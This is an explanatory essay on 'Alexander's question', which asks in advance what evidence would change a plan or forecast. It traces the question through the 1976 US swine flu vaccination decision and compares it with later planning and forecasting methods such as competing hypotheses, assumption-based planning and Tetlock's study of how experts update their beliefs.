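# Alexander's question: asking in advance what would change your prediction

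## What did Alexander ask in 1976, and how did it become a method?

Alexander's question is a way to check a plan or prediction before settling on it: what new evidence, arriving when, would make us change it, and to what? It is named after Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington. He raised a version of it in March 1976, while advising the US government on whether to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu, and got no answer. Ten years later, two Harvard professors, the presidential scholar Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, presented the question under his name in *Thinking in Time*, a book on how officials can use history in making decisions.

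### The swine flu decision

Neustadt had already studied the episode with Harvey Fineberg, a physician at Harvard's School of Public Health. Joseph Califano, who became Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare in January 1977, had asked them to reconstruct it for the lessons a department head could draw. Their book, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), begins at Fort Dix, an Army training center in New Jersey, where many recruits reported respiratory ailments in January 1976. One refused hospitalization, went on an overnight hike and died. The state laboratory traced several cases to the Victoria strain of influenza, then dominant, but could not identify the virus in some others, and those cultures went to the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. On February 12 the CDC's laboratory chief, Walter Dowdle, reported that four of the men, including the one who died, had swine flu.

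Four cases were enough to alarm the specialists. The men could have caught the virus from other people, and nobody had reported that many swine flu cases away from pigs since the late 1920s. No one under 50 would have specific antibodies. Experts blamed a swine-type virus for the 1918 pandemic, which they associated with some 20 million deaths worldwide and 500,000 in the United States, many among adults in their twenties and early thirties. No laboratory test could show whether the Fort Dix virus was as dangerous. Many experts also believed that pandemics came about once a decade, and the last two had come in 1957 and 1968. That same week Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected influenza specialists, argued in the *New York Times* for an eleven-year cycle and warned that another pandemic was coming.

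David Sencer, the CDC's director, chaired the March 10 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the expert panel that advised the government on vaccines. After hours of discussion, the members agreed that a pandemic was possible, that nobody could estimate how severe it would be, and that people under 50 had no natural protection. No one expected a repeat of 1918, since antibiotics would hold down the death rate. But according to Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Sencer Decides*, the members had 1918 in mind, and none would argue that the new virus was sure to be mild. Sencer thought that Reuel Stallones, dean of public health at the University of Texas, gave the best summary. Stallones said that a new strain was passing between people, that every earlier new strain had led to a pandemic, and that for the first time there was both the knowledge and the time to immunize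 everybody. "If we believe in preventive medicine," he concluded, "we have no choice."

Sencer set out the consensus in a nine-page memorandum meant to be passed up to President Gerald Ford. He called the situation "go or no go," set a goal of immunizing 213 million people in three months and estimated the cost at $134 million. The deadline was two weeks away because manufacturers had to buy eggs to grow the vaccine in. Ford announced the program before the end of March.

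Injections began on October 1, later than planned, after difficulties over children's doses and legal liability. More than 40 million civilians received them, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. No pandemic came. Officials suspended the program on December 16 to assess statistical evidence linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralyzing and sometimes fatal condition. They never resumed mass immunization.

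### What Alexander said, and who remembered it

Alexander was the committee's main advocate of pausing for more evidence. His reasons were mostly medical. He told Neustadt and Fineberg afterward that one should be conservative about putting foreign material into the human body, especially into 200 million bodies, and should not give people a vaccine they did not need. He also expected the public to cooperate once flu had appeared somewhere. He thought an outbreak in Denver, for example, would make it possible to immunize Seattle, because everybody would move fast.

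At the meeting, Alexander asked questions and made comments where he could rather than giving a speech. He spoke so mildly that other members later recalled only something vague about "stockpiling," which meant making and storing the vaccine but starting injections only if the disease reappeared. Alexander himself made light of his remarks.

The wording of Alexander's question comes from Harold Schmeck, a *New York Times* reporter who attended the committee meeting as an observer. Neustadt and Fineberg quote his recollection that Alexander asked "at what point do we stop going on with our preparations" for mass vaccination and switch to storing the vaccine. Alexander meant a point "in terms both of progress of our preparations and progress of the disease." Schmeck added: "He asked this seriously. It was not answered."

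This is thin sourcing for a remark that later gave its name to a method. Schmeck was speaking from memory, a year or more after the meeting. Alexander's own recollections, as Neustadt and Fineberg print them, are about medical caution and public cooperation and do not include the question. The two investigators did try to get at least three accounts of any event that three or more people had attended, and they checked attributed quotations with the speakers. The other members' hazy memory of stockpiling fits what Schmeck said, but it does not confirm the part Neustadt and Fineberg cared about most, Alexander's request for criteria.

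They thought the word "stockpiling" trivialized Alexander's suggestion, because he had raised both the possibility of waiting and the rules for deciding when to stop. They set out the choice that the committee never debated. If injections were to start automatically once the vaccine existed, what evidence about the spread of the disease should stop them? If not, what evidence should start them? In Schmeck's version, Alexander had asked only about stopping.

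Sencer could have asked Alexander to say more but chose not to. The day before, Sencer and his staff had discussed stockpiling and dismissed it as too slow. A vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, but infection causes illness within a few days. Flu could therefore spread through a whole city before the shots took effect, and air travelers would carry it further. Clinics, private doctors, volunteers and the public would also need time to respond. Skeptics in the states later disputed this, but it was the CDC's view when the committee met.

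Blame was also a concern. John Seal, another federal health official, recalled that either he or a colleague had described to Sencer a scenario in which a pandemic killed people and it then came out that officials had made the vaccine and "they put it in the refrigerator." The public would conclude that they had done nothing.

Alexander would have had support from Martin Goldfield, the New Jersey epidemiologist who had sent the Fort Dix cultures to Atlanta, and from one of Goldfield's colleagues. Both wanted to separate making the vaccine from giving it, and were evidently eager to explain why, but Sencer did not encourage them. The committee considered manufacture first and got little further. According to the minutes, the members agreed that production must proceed and that there should be a plan for giving the vaccine.

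### From a remark to a general question

The general wording dates from 1978 and grew out of an argument about program reviews. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had recommended that the department set key points for formally reevaluating any decision based on very limited scientific data. Sencer replied that officials had done so in June, July and December 1976. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg partly agreed with him but thought a schedule of reviews was of little use by itself, because nobody had written down what the reviewers should check.

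Sencer had combined manufacture, planning, injection and surveillance into one decision with one deadline, although only the start of manufacturing was that urgent. The decision rested on a long list of assumptions that he had never spelled out, including that one dose per person would be enough, that the eggs would give a high yield, that the states could run the clinics, and that Congress would not have to pass a law on liability. This omission left Ford without grounds to reconsider in the summer. The only "if" he had publicly expressed in March was whether a pandemic would come, so he could not change course as long as Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told him that one remained possible, with its probability "unknown."

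Neustadt and Fineberg proposed two ways to expose the assumptions before a decision. Officials could break the issue into parts and have the experts argue each part in terms of probability. Or they could try to answer the question Alexander had "in effect" asked Sencer: "What evidence on which things, when and why," would make the government change its proposed course, "and to what?"

The 1978 version, given with the words "in effect," considerably rewrites the question Schmeck remembered. He recalled a question about a single switch, from immunizing to stockpiling, based on the progress of the disease and of the preparations. The 1978 version specifies neither the evidence nor the new course, so trouble with dosages or side effects could count as evidence, and the new course could be something other than stockpiling. It also includes a "why," so the person answering must explain how the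 evidence bears on the plan.

The report ends with an appendix of "Useful Questions" for the next pandemic threat. Most of them concern the virus, the vaccine and the running of a program. The last group prepares for review:

- Which deadlines do you see for decision and action, what is the reason for each, and which of them could move?
- When and how should we go back over these questions and answers, given the deadlines and any new information?
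- What new information would cause you to change your recommendations, which ones, and in what ways?

Neustadt and Fineberg doubted that anyone would want to put the whole list to any single group of experts, but they thought officials should ask the last question of every group, whatever its expertise.

### Odds, and a substitute for them

They suspected that the argument in probabilities was the better of the two exercises. The committee had never had such an argument. Kilbourne, who attended the March meeting as a guest, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others seem to have privately put the chance between 2 and 20 percent, but they gave these figures to Neustadt and Fineberg later and did not debate them at the meeting. One member may therefore have thought a pandemic ten times as likely as a colleague did, without either finding out.

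The purpose of asking experts for odds is to find out whether they disagree and why. Once one expert puts a number on an event, the others can compare it with their own. If two numbers differ, somebody asks why, and both experts have to explain their reasoning in detail. The odds are still subjective, and much of their value comes from these explanations.

Stallones later drew the investigators a table with four cells to show how the committee had reasoned. Having a program served public health whether or not a pandemic came, and so did having neither. Only a pandemic without a program meant avoidable harm. By that table, the program is the better choice whether the chance of a pandemic is 20 percent or 2 percent, because the table includes no harm from vaccinating people against a disease that never arrives. Neustadt and Fineberg called this simplistic. The country ended up with a program,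 no pandemic, and cases of Guillain-Barré to account for.

Doctors still disliked giving odds. Some weeks after the meeting, several of the scientists anonymously contributed estimates to an academic study of the swine flu decision, but they resented quantifying their judgments. They thought it was unprofessional to express a view in terms they couldn't call scientific, and worse to do it in front of laymen, who might misunderstand a precise figure. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give odds to Ford or to David Mathews, Califano's predecessor.

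That refusal is why Neustadt and Fineberg recommended Alexander's question as "the nearest substitute we can suggest for probability analysis." Experts can answer it in terms of cases, places and dates, without hurting their professional pride. Their answers still show what the recommendation depends on, and a later reviewer can compare them with events. But the question is only a partial substitute, because it can leave disagreements about probability hidden. A member who put the chance of a pandemic at 2 percent and one who put it at 20 percent might both have named a second outbreak as their reason to begin injections.

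### The named method

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Neustadt and May took both exercises from public health and offered them to anyone making a decision in government. The exercises are part of a longer routine. According to Rick Chersicla, writing for the site Field Grade Leader, a staff first sorts the situation into what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. A presumption is something people take as true without having established it, and on which a decision depends. The staff then compares the present case with any past one that comes to mind, and traces the history of the issue. *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a reader's summary of the book, places the odds and Alexander's question after these steps, among the checks on presumptions to make when discussion turns to options.

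By 1986 there was also a technique for experts who balk at giving odds. Neustadt and May credited it to an academic colleague with long government experience, and Gina Kolata quotes it in *Flu* (1999), her history of the 1918 pandemic. The official asks the expert to imagine the two of them at a press briefing, then asks whether it would be right to tell the reporters that the odds are X. If not, the official tries Y. The aim is for the other experts to hear the basis of each estimate before the lay official has to say yes or no.

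The account of Alexander's part had also become more detailed. In Kolata's paraphrase of the book, he asked what the members would have to learn before they reconsidered preparing to vaccinate the country. He asked whether it would be evidence that every case was mild or that only the Fort Dix soldiers had caught the disease, and whether the timing or location of outbreaks would matter. None of these details appears in what Schmeck told the investigators. Neustadt and May thought that pursuing the question would have raised others that nobody asked, about the trade-off between side effects and flu, scheduled reviews, and severity as distinct from spread.

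The larger change was in what the question tested, which in 1978 was a proposed course of action. *A Framework for Foresight* (Joe Donato, 2024) describes the 1986 method as asking what new evidence might change a current presumption. Neustadt and May's reason was that the question exposes "causal associations thought to be validated by past experience." In the swine flu case of 1976, leading experts assumed that a pandemic follows whenever the surface proteins of the circulating virus change sharply, though they had observations from only three pandemic years. To test the plan, one would ask what should stop the injections, but to test the presumption, one would ask what should make the experts doubt that a new strain brings a pandemic. A spring and summer without a second outbreak would be an obvious candidate. The same test works on a belief with no plan attached, such as a forecast.

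After a decision turns out badly, it is easy to find the question that would have prevented it. If one reporter's memory is right, Alexander did ask his question in March 1976, and Goldfield was ready to speak. But Neustadt and his co-authors already knew that no pandemic had come when they picked Alexander's remark out of a long day's discussion. Somebody also made the point about the refrigerator at the time, and if the virus had returned that autumn, the lesson might have come from that remark instead.

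## How is the question answered, and could waiting have worked in 1976?

Alexander came close to answering his own question. Soon after the CDC presented the program to state health officials on April 2, he wrote to Sencer urging "some hesitation" before injections began. Neustadt and Fineberg print the letter, which is better evidence of his view than Schmeck's memory of the March meeting. Alexander accepted that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it, but he did not agree that they had to carry out the plan "unless there was another swine outbreak." He wrote that "the subject is dead" if significant outbreaks appeared in the United States or the southern hemisphere, but he thought there was still time to be cautious if none had appeared by September.

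The letter names a kind of evidence (outbreaks), a date (September), and what to do in either case (inject people or keep the vaccine in storage). A full answer also needs to say which presumption the evidence bears on and set a threshold for how much evidence is enough, which the word "significant" does not do.

The presumption matters because how serious a finding is depends on what the plan assumes. Spring field trials showed that a single dose worked poorly in children. Albert Sabin, who had developed the live polio vaccine, thought this strengthened the case for waiting, since children had been the chief spreaders in earlier pandemics. But the committee had never counted on vaccinated people to protect everyone else. Members who wanted only to protect each person injected treated the result as a dosage problem and ordered more trials.

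Without a threshold, a false alarm can set off the whole plan. In July the CDC investigated reports of swine flu in Manila and Taiwan, all of which were wrong. For four days in August, swine flu was a possible cause of the deaths that followed an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. In November a man in Concordia, Missouri, turned out to have had the virus with no direct link to pigs, but investigators found no spread from person to person. The CDC's outline of a stockpiling plan would have started nationwide vaccination on "evidence of reappearance" of the virus in humans, a condition that, read literally, the Missouri case alone would have met.

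Officials also need a threshold for the evidence that would make them stop vaccinating. On October 11, three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died shortly after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic. The county suspended vaccination, and nine states followed. The CDC pointed out only afterward that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some were bound to die soon after a flu shot.

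Somebody also has to prepare the alternative while the original plan goes ahead. In June, when Sabin proposed switching to a stockpile, several state officials replied that their plans were too far along to start again.

### Two deadlines

The two-week deadline in March concerned the supply of eggs. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that manufacturers had just finished the next season's vaccine and would normally have slaughtered the roosters that fertilized the eggs. Without the roosters, they would have been unable to resume production for several months. Donald Millar ran the program under Sencer at the CDC.

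The deadline for injecting people was much later. Sencer's memorandum called for a campaign in full operation by the beginning of September and finished by the end of November. Even on the more optimistic schedule officials adopted in late March, injections would not begin until July. For at least three months there would be nothing to inject, so the government could have ordered the vaccine, planned the clinics and left the decision to inject people open without delaying any injections.

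Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, gave Neustadt and Fineberg the case against this. "So why decide twice?" he asked. He said the president had enough decisions to make and might look indecisive or cheap if he held back on part of the plan. This objection to waiting is political and doesn't depend on how fast flu spreads.

### The stockpiling timetable

The harder case for waiting begins once the vaccine is ready. CDC staff analyzed this option in a short paper in May, which Sencer used against Sabin at a meeting of advisers in Bethesda, Maryland, on June 21 and 22. The staff assumed that people at high risk would get their shots in the fall anyway, and that the states would store the remaining vaccine and keep key staff on standby. Money was not a major obstacle, since storage would cost about $240,000 a year and a year's delay would cost $7 to 8 million in total, apart from extra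 surveillance. The staff concluded that "the whole issue of stockpiling then becomes a question of time."

Officials in 1976 had two earlier pandemics to go by. Shots take two weeks to work, so vaccination has to finish at least two weeks before the outbreak it is meant to prevent.

| Weeks from first isolation of the virus | 1957 | 1968 | Latest finish for vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First civilian outbreak | 3 | 7 | 1 to 5 |
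| Outbreaks in a third of the states | 10 | 12 | 8 to 10 |
| Peak of the epidemic | 14 | 15 | 12 to 13 |

Finishing vaccination before the first outbreak was clearly impossible, so the staff aimed to finish before a third of the states had outbreaks, which allowed 8 to 10 weeks. They estimated that a campaign would need at least 9 to 11 weeks from the order to start, including two to four for publicity, hiring and training, and about seven to inject 160 million people. They assumed for the seven weeks that 4,000 jet injectors would each give 1,000 shots a day, six days a week.

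These ranges overlap. A campaign of nine or ten weeks would finish in time if the virus spread as it had in 1968, but even the fastest campaign would be a week late if it spread as it had in 1957. The staff thought some of the less populated states could probably meet the goal, but would not base national policy on success in those states alone.

Small changes in the assumptions matter when the margins are this narrow. Neustadt and Fineberg questioned the assumptions that injections would be given only six days a week, that many workers would have to be hired and trained from scratch, and that commitment to a standby program would fade. Working on Sundays would shorten forty days of injections from nearly seven weeks to less than six, which would cut the campaign to roughly 8 to 10 weeks, the same as the time available. But the staff had allowed no time to confirm a new outbreak before giving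 the order.

They also conceded that they might have overestimated the speed of the virus, since nobody had ever detected such a change so early or in so small an outbreak. By the time of the Bethesda meeting, more than 18 weeks had passed since the CDC identified the Fort Dix virus. On the timetable of 1957 or 1968, the epidemic would already have peaked. The 1918 pandemic was a possible counterexample, because Sencer and Millar point out that widespread outbreaks did not follow the April outbreak at Fort Riley until late summer. Alexander had used 1918 to argue the opposite, that there would be a longer warning before the first severe wave.

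Officials in the skeptical states later told Neustadt and Fineberg that, given the vaccine, they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. One state commissioner said six weeks. Either would have fitted the CDC's window, but these officials were speaking in hindsight and had held back from the program. The actual campaign gives little support to their claims. In its best week it reached 6.4 million people, about a quarter of the weekly number the CDC paper required. But no swine flu was spreading that week, and many people saw no reason to get vaccinated. Some small states still vaccinated 80 percent of their adults. Nobody knows how fast the other states would have vaccinated people if flu had been causing deaths.

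### Detecting a second outbreak

In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have asked for the same program but tied the start of injections to an automatic trigger, "say a second outbreak of a given size." An automatic trigger would also have addressed any fear that the White House or the budget office might later refuse to act. Neustadt and Fineberg did not propose a size. A low number would have brought more false alarms, while a high one would have used up some of the 8 to 10 weeks.

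A trigger also depends on somebody noticing the outbreak. The World Health Organization (WHO) chose to wait in 1976, and the historian Dehner (2010) argues in *WHO Knows Best?* that its policy would have failed in a real pandemic. Influenza experts meeting in Geneva on April 7 and 8 listed storing the vaccine in bulk as the first option for countries able to make it, and relied on the WHO's surveillance network to show whether more was necessary. The network had large gaps, especially in poorer countries. It also depended on what governments could or would report, and was meant to sample flu activity broadly. Dehner thinks it would probably not have detected the virus until it caused regional epidemics. Countries with a stockpile would then have been "hard pressed" to distribute it, and those that had waited to begin production would have had no chance.

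Most countries could not have copied the American program. Donald Henderson, who led the WHO's smallpox campaign and had met European vaccine makers, wrote to Neustadt in 1979 that the decision to wait was "borne of necessity." That decision is therefore weak evidence that the experts in Geneva judged the risk better than Sencer.

Dehner's argument is a stronger objection to relying on the worldwide network than to relying on a trigger inside the United States, where every state had been on alert since February. Dowdle, the CDC's laboratory chief, who helped draft the Geneva recommendations, told Dehner that by April even poor surveillance "should have picked up something."

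### When waiting is the better bet

The CDC staff asked whether a delayed campaign could meet a target. They did not estimate how much less effective the campaign would be if it missed the target by a week or two, although the epidemics of 1957 and 1968 had peaked several weeks after reaching a third of the states.

Let p be the chance of a pandemic, and L the loss that prompt vaccination would prevent if one came. Let c be the avoidable cost and harm of injecting everyone, leaving out the vaccine itself, which the government buys either way. Let d be the share of L that waiting gives up. Injecting people at once costs c whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if there is no pandemic, and c + dL if there is one, so its expected cost is p(c + dL). Ignoring storage and false alarms, waiting is better when p(c + dL) is less than c, or:

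d < (1 − p)c / (pL)

The table shows the largest share of the benefit that waiting could give up and still be the better choice.

| Chance of a pandemic | c/L = 0.02 | c/L = 0.05 | c/L = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 98 percent | any share | any share |
| 10 percent | 18 percent | 45 percent | 90 percent |
| 20 percent | 8 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent |

In March, most committee members privately put the chance between 2 and 20 percent. With c/L at 0.05, a member at 2 percent should have wanted to wait however slow the later campaign would be. A member at 20 percent should have agreed to wait only if waiting would lose less than a fifth of the benefit.

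The ratio c/L is open to dispute. In an economic analysis published the day before injections began, Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. They put the cost of giving the vaccine at 50 cents a person, or about $107 million for 213 million people. If vaccination prevented the whole $6 billion loss, c/L would be a little under 0.02; if it prevented half, c/L would be a little under 0.04.

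Those figures leave out harm from the vaccine. By January 1977 the estimated risk of dying from Guillain-Barré syndrome, the side effect that ended Sencer's program, was 1 in 2 million after a flu shot, or about 107 deaths if everyone had been vaccinated. Sencer's memorandum attributed more than 33,000 deaths to the 1968–69 pandemic. If we count only deaths, and assume a similar pandemic and a vaccine that prevented them all, c/L is about 0.003. At a 10 percent chance of a pandemic, waiting would have been right only if it gave up less than 3 percent of the benefit. This is the best argument for Sencer's choice, and the Guillain-Barré deaths barely weaken it.

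Other harms are harder to count. In December 1976 a CDC immunization official reported that measles cases were up 64 percent from the year before and blamed the swine flu program for diverting resources. Neustadt and Fineberg would also count the damage to the CDC's reputation, which could make people less willing to listen to its next warning.

Sencer and Millar still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later, though they allowed that the decision deserved "serious question and debate." Kilbourne also defended immediate vaccination, "not stockpiling," in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sencer and Millar argued that the disease could have spread faster than officials could mobilize, and that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. They called the potential cost of a pandemic "inestimable but astronomical" and the cost of an unnecessary campaign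 minimal. But if L has no upper limit, the calculation favors injecting everyone at almost any chance above zero, so an official would need some estimate of L to distinguish the Fort Dix outbreak from a much weaker threat.

The estimated chance of a pandemic should also have changed as the months passed. In March, as Dowdle recalls in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, the evidence did not point either way. By July there had been five quiet months, and how far they should have lowered the estimate depended on how good surveillance was. Suppose the estimate in March was 10 percent. If surveillance had an 80 percent chance of detecting a pandemic virus by July, the quiet months should have cut the estimate to about 2 percent. With a 30 percent chance of detection, it should have fallen only to about 7 percent. Dehner's finding and Dowdle's remark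 about April therefore affect p as well as the speed of a response.

A later review of research on how flu spreads, *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza*, gives some support to the lower estimates. It puts the reproduction number of the Fort Dix virus at 1.2, meaning each infected person passed the virus on to 1.2 others on average. An outbreak dies out if that number stays below 1. The number was barely above 1 in a crowded army camp and may well have been lower elsewhere, but nobody had this estimate in 1976.

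### The reviews of June and July

The advisers at Bethesda debated waiting, and Sabin argued for it at length. He wanted local volunteers trained to vaccinate a whole area in one or two days. But nobody had said in March how many months without an outbreak should count against the program, so the committees had no standard for judging the lack of outbreaks. They discussed whether stockpiling was feasible, and only the CDC had a written analysis of that.

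The minutes also record a gloomier view than the CDC paper supports, that most vaccination programs would take two to three months and a pandemic strain could become widespread in less than two. In the paper, the estimated ranges for the time needed and the time available overlapped. Stallones had begun to find Alexander persuasive, but he told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC's objections, reinforced by the state officials, had made up his mind. A clear majority voted to go on.

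Yet officials already had an unspoken trigger for children. One of those present told Neustadt and Fineberg that if a pandemic came, they would give children single shots of the stronger vaccine despite the discomfort, but that they could not do so without another big outbreak because mothers would object. The government was in effect waiting for evidence before giving these shots to people under 18, even though it was telling everyone that waiting could not work.

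On July 19 Ford asked Cooper whether any of their assumptions about the disease had changed since March. Cooper said no, because the probability was still "unknown," although most specialists by then thought it was falling every week. That day Cooper had sent the White House a paper that mentioned but rejected ending the program or limiting it to people at high risk. Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign that the paper influenced Ford. If somebody had told Ford in March that the chance was about 10 percent and would be closer to 2 percent if the summer stayed quiet, he would have gotten a different answer to the same question.

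### Evidence that comes late, or that nobody listed

Some evidence, such as proof that a new flu is severe, cannot arrive in time to prevent every death. There was no laboratory test for severity, so British researchers tried infecting six volunteers with the Fort Dix virus. One had a moderate illness, two had mild ones and three had no symptoms. But the researchers had grown the virus in eggs, which weakens it, and Dehner reports that many experts gave the result little weight. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote that to learn that another 1918 had begun, "some people have to die." A plan that waits for proof of severity accepts some of those deaths, which are part of d in the calculation.

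Other evidence concerns things that nobody at the meeting has thought of. The program's longest delay came from insurers, who refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers. Nobody at the department had spoken to the insurers directly before June. But a CDC official had drafted a proposal on the manufacturers' liability in January, before the Fort Dix outbreak, and it had stalled in Washington. A panel of flu specialists would probably not have mentioned the insurance problem if asked what would change the plan, but the manufacturers' lawyers might have.

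Guillain-Barré syndrome, the side effect that ended the program, was partly foreseeable. A Minnesota doctor who reported a case in November had just heard about the risk on an educational tape, and a state official who searched the medical literature found earlier case reports. But Sencer and Millar note that doctors had by then connected the syndrome with more than 50 kinds of earlier event, including being struck by lightning. At about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, a trial with a few thousand volunteers would probably have had no cases.

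Officials could have expected some rare harm without knowing which. The CDC had set up a surveillance center to look for unexpected side effects but had not decided what to do if it found one, so Sencer and his advisers had to improvise when the reports came in. On December 13, the experts he telephoned thought the program should continue. The next day, the CDC announced 54 cases of Guillain-Barré in ten states, 30 of them in people who had been vaccinated. On December 16, the experts recommended a one-month suspension, partly because nobody had yet measured the risk, so it could not be stated on a consent form.

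Sencer and Millar argue that if swine flu had been spreading at the time, the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed this risk. An answer written in March would therefore have needed two thresholds for suspending the program over a serious side effect, a low one if there was no swine flu and a much higher one if there was.

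## Who uses the question, and does answering it in advance change minds?

Applied historians, who use history to inform present decisions, still recommend the question under Alexander's name. Donato, an Army Reserve captain and a historian at the US Army Center of Military History, proposed in 2024 that planners ask it about Western war aims in Ukraine. His sample answer was that if Ukraine could not significantly increase its own arms production in the coming months, it might be unable to keep its forces in the field, and planners would have to reconsider when to negotiate peace.

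That answer covers the evidence, the presumption it bears on and the change of course, but it is vaguer about the threshold and the date. Two planners could therefore look at the same production figures that autumn and disagree about whether it was time to reconsider.

There are few documented cases of governments using the question. Donato points out that Neustadt and May's methods resemble parts of the Army's formal planning process and the "structured analytic techniques" of US intelligence, which are set procedures for checking one's own reasoning. He urges officials to adopt the methods formally. His example of success is President Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when he and his advisers kept re-examining their presumptions as information came in. But that was 14 years before Alexander asked his question, so it is evidence for the general habit of rechecking assumptions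 and not for the question itself.

### Three parallel methods

Analysts and planners have worked out similar ideas in more detail under other names. Richards Heuer, the CIA's methodologist for analysis in the late 1970s, designed a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses for especially difficult problems. Heuer (1999) describes its eight steps in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst lists the possible explanations or outcomes across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely. In the last step, the analyst names future observations that would suggest events are taking a different course. Heuer thought naming them in advance would make it "more difficult for you to rationalize such developments" if they occurred.

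The table also helps with a common weakness in answers to Alexander's question. People can easily name evidence that is just as likely if they are right as if they are wrong. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. His practice example asks whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein would not help, because he might promise retaliation and do nothing, or the reverse. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be useful evidence, because they were more likely if Iraq was planning an attack.

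Heuer applied the same reasoning to missing evidence. In 1998 US intelligence reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons in the near term, and India then tested them. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer suggests that analysts should have asked whether they would expect to see any preparations if India was hiding them. The same problem arose during the quiet spring and summer of 1976.

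Heuer's last step doesn't include a date, a threshold or a new plan. Analysts inform decisions that other people make, so they can stop once they have revised a probability. Heuer wrote the articles his book is based on between 1978 and 1986, the years between Neustadt's two books on the subject, but his chapter's notes don't cite Neustadt or May, so the methods are best treated as parallel.

Assumption-based planning starts from a plan. James Dewar and colleagues developed the method for the US Army at RAND, a policy research institute, and published it in *Assumption-based planning* (Dewar, 1993). RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) attributes many unwelcome surprises to the failure of an assumption that an organization's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Planners therefore begin by listing the plan's assumptions. They pick out those that are both vulnerable and "load-bearing,"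 meaning that the plan would have to change significantly if they failed. For each, they look for signposts, observable events that would show that the assumption is failing.

The method ends with two kinds of preparation, which Dewar also sets out in a later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*. Shaping actions help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions prepare the organization in case the assumption fails. In the swine flu program, talking to the insurers in March would have been a shaping action, and training local volunteers for a rapid campaign a hedging action. These preparations go further than Alexander's question, because planners do some of the work before any evidence arrives. But a signpost is only a warning, and somebody still has to decide how to respond. There is no clear evidence that Dewar took the idea from Alexander's question.

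Adaptive policy planning fills that gap by adding triggers to signposts like Dewar's. A trigger is a value of a signpost at which officials take an action they have already chosen, such as correcting the policy or reassessing the whole policy. Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave proposed the approach in *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Policy-Making* (2001).

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan for protecting London from tidal floods is a working example. The planners did not know how fast the sea would rise, so they prepared several alternative sequences of works. The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defenses. For each major project, planners estimate when the existing defenses will stop being adequate, then count back the years needed to design and build new ones. The CDC staff did the same calculation, in weeks rather than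 years, when they asked how late a vaccination campaign could start. If the sea rises faster than expected, the decision has to come sooner. In its ten-year review, published in 2023, the agency moved the raising of defenses upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Planners without a list of indicators might have done the same, so we can't tell from this one plan how much the list contributed.

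Triggers work best when officials can measure the evidence continuously and know roughly how they will respond, as with sea level. Triggers are harder to set for a war or a new disease, where the most important evidence may be something nobody has thought to measure.

The philosopher Karl Popper made an older, more general version of the same demand. He argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, and later that scientists should agree beforehand on which observations would refute it.

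### How far experts moved

The most direct evidence on whether people keep to such commitments comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political and economic forecasts for 20 years. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he gathered 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialties. Tetlock reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

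In one part of the project, experts committed to three estimates before the event: how likely their own understanding of the situation was to be right, how likely an outcome was if they were right, and how likely the same outcome was if a rival view was right. In effect, they answered Alexander's question by specifying what evidence would change their minds, and by how much.

The amount comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let p be the expert's confidence in their own view, a the chance of the outcome if that view is right, and b the chance of the outcome if the rival view is right. If the outcome occurs, the expert's new confidence should be:

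pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose an expert is 70 percent sure that a government has solid public support. The expert gives the government an 80 percent chance of winning the next election if it has that support, and a 30 percent chance if the rival view is right. The expert's confidence should then fall to 40 percent if the government loses and rise to 86 percent if it wins.

Tetlock compared how much experts changed their beliefs with the change their own numbers implied. The results differed by thinking style, which he described with two labels borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while "foxes" combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, after a wrong forecast foxes made an average of 59 percent of the implied change and hedgehogs only 19 percent.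 After a correct forecast, foxes averaged 60 percent and hedgehogs 80 percent.

Applied to the election example, where confidence begins at 70 percent, those averages give the following results.

| | Confidence if the government loses | Confidence if the government wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 40 percent | 86 percent |
| Average fox | 52 percent | 80 percent |
| Average hedgehog | 64 percent | 83 percent |

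The fox underreacts to good and bad news by about the same proportion, while the hedgehog accepts most of the good news and little of the bad. By the expert's own numbers, the government has a 65 percent chance of winning, and at those odds the possible gains and losses of confidence should cancel out on average. They almost exactly do for the fox, but the hedgehog can expect to gain about 6 percentage points from the election. Over a series of such questions, the hedgehog would grow steadily more certain, even if the results taken together gave no reason for it.

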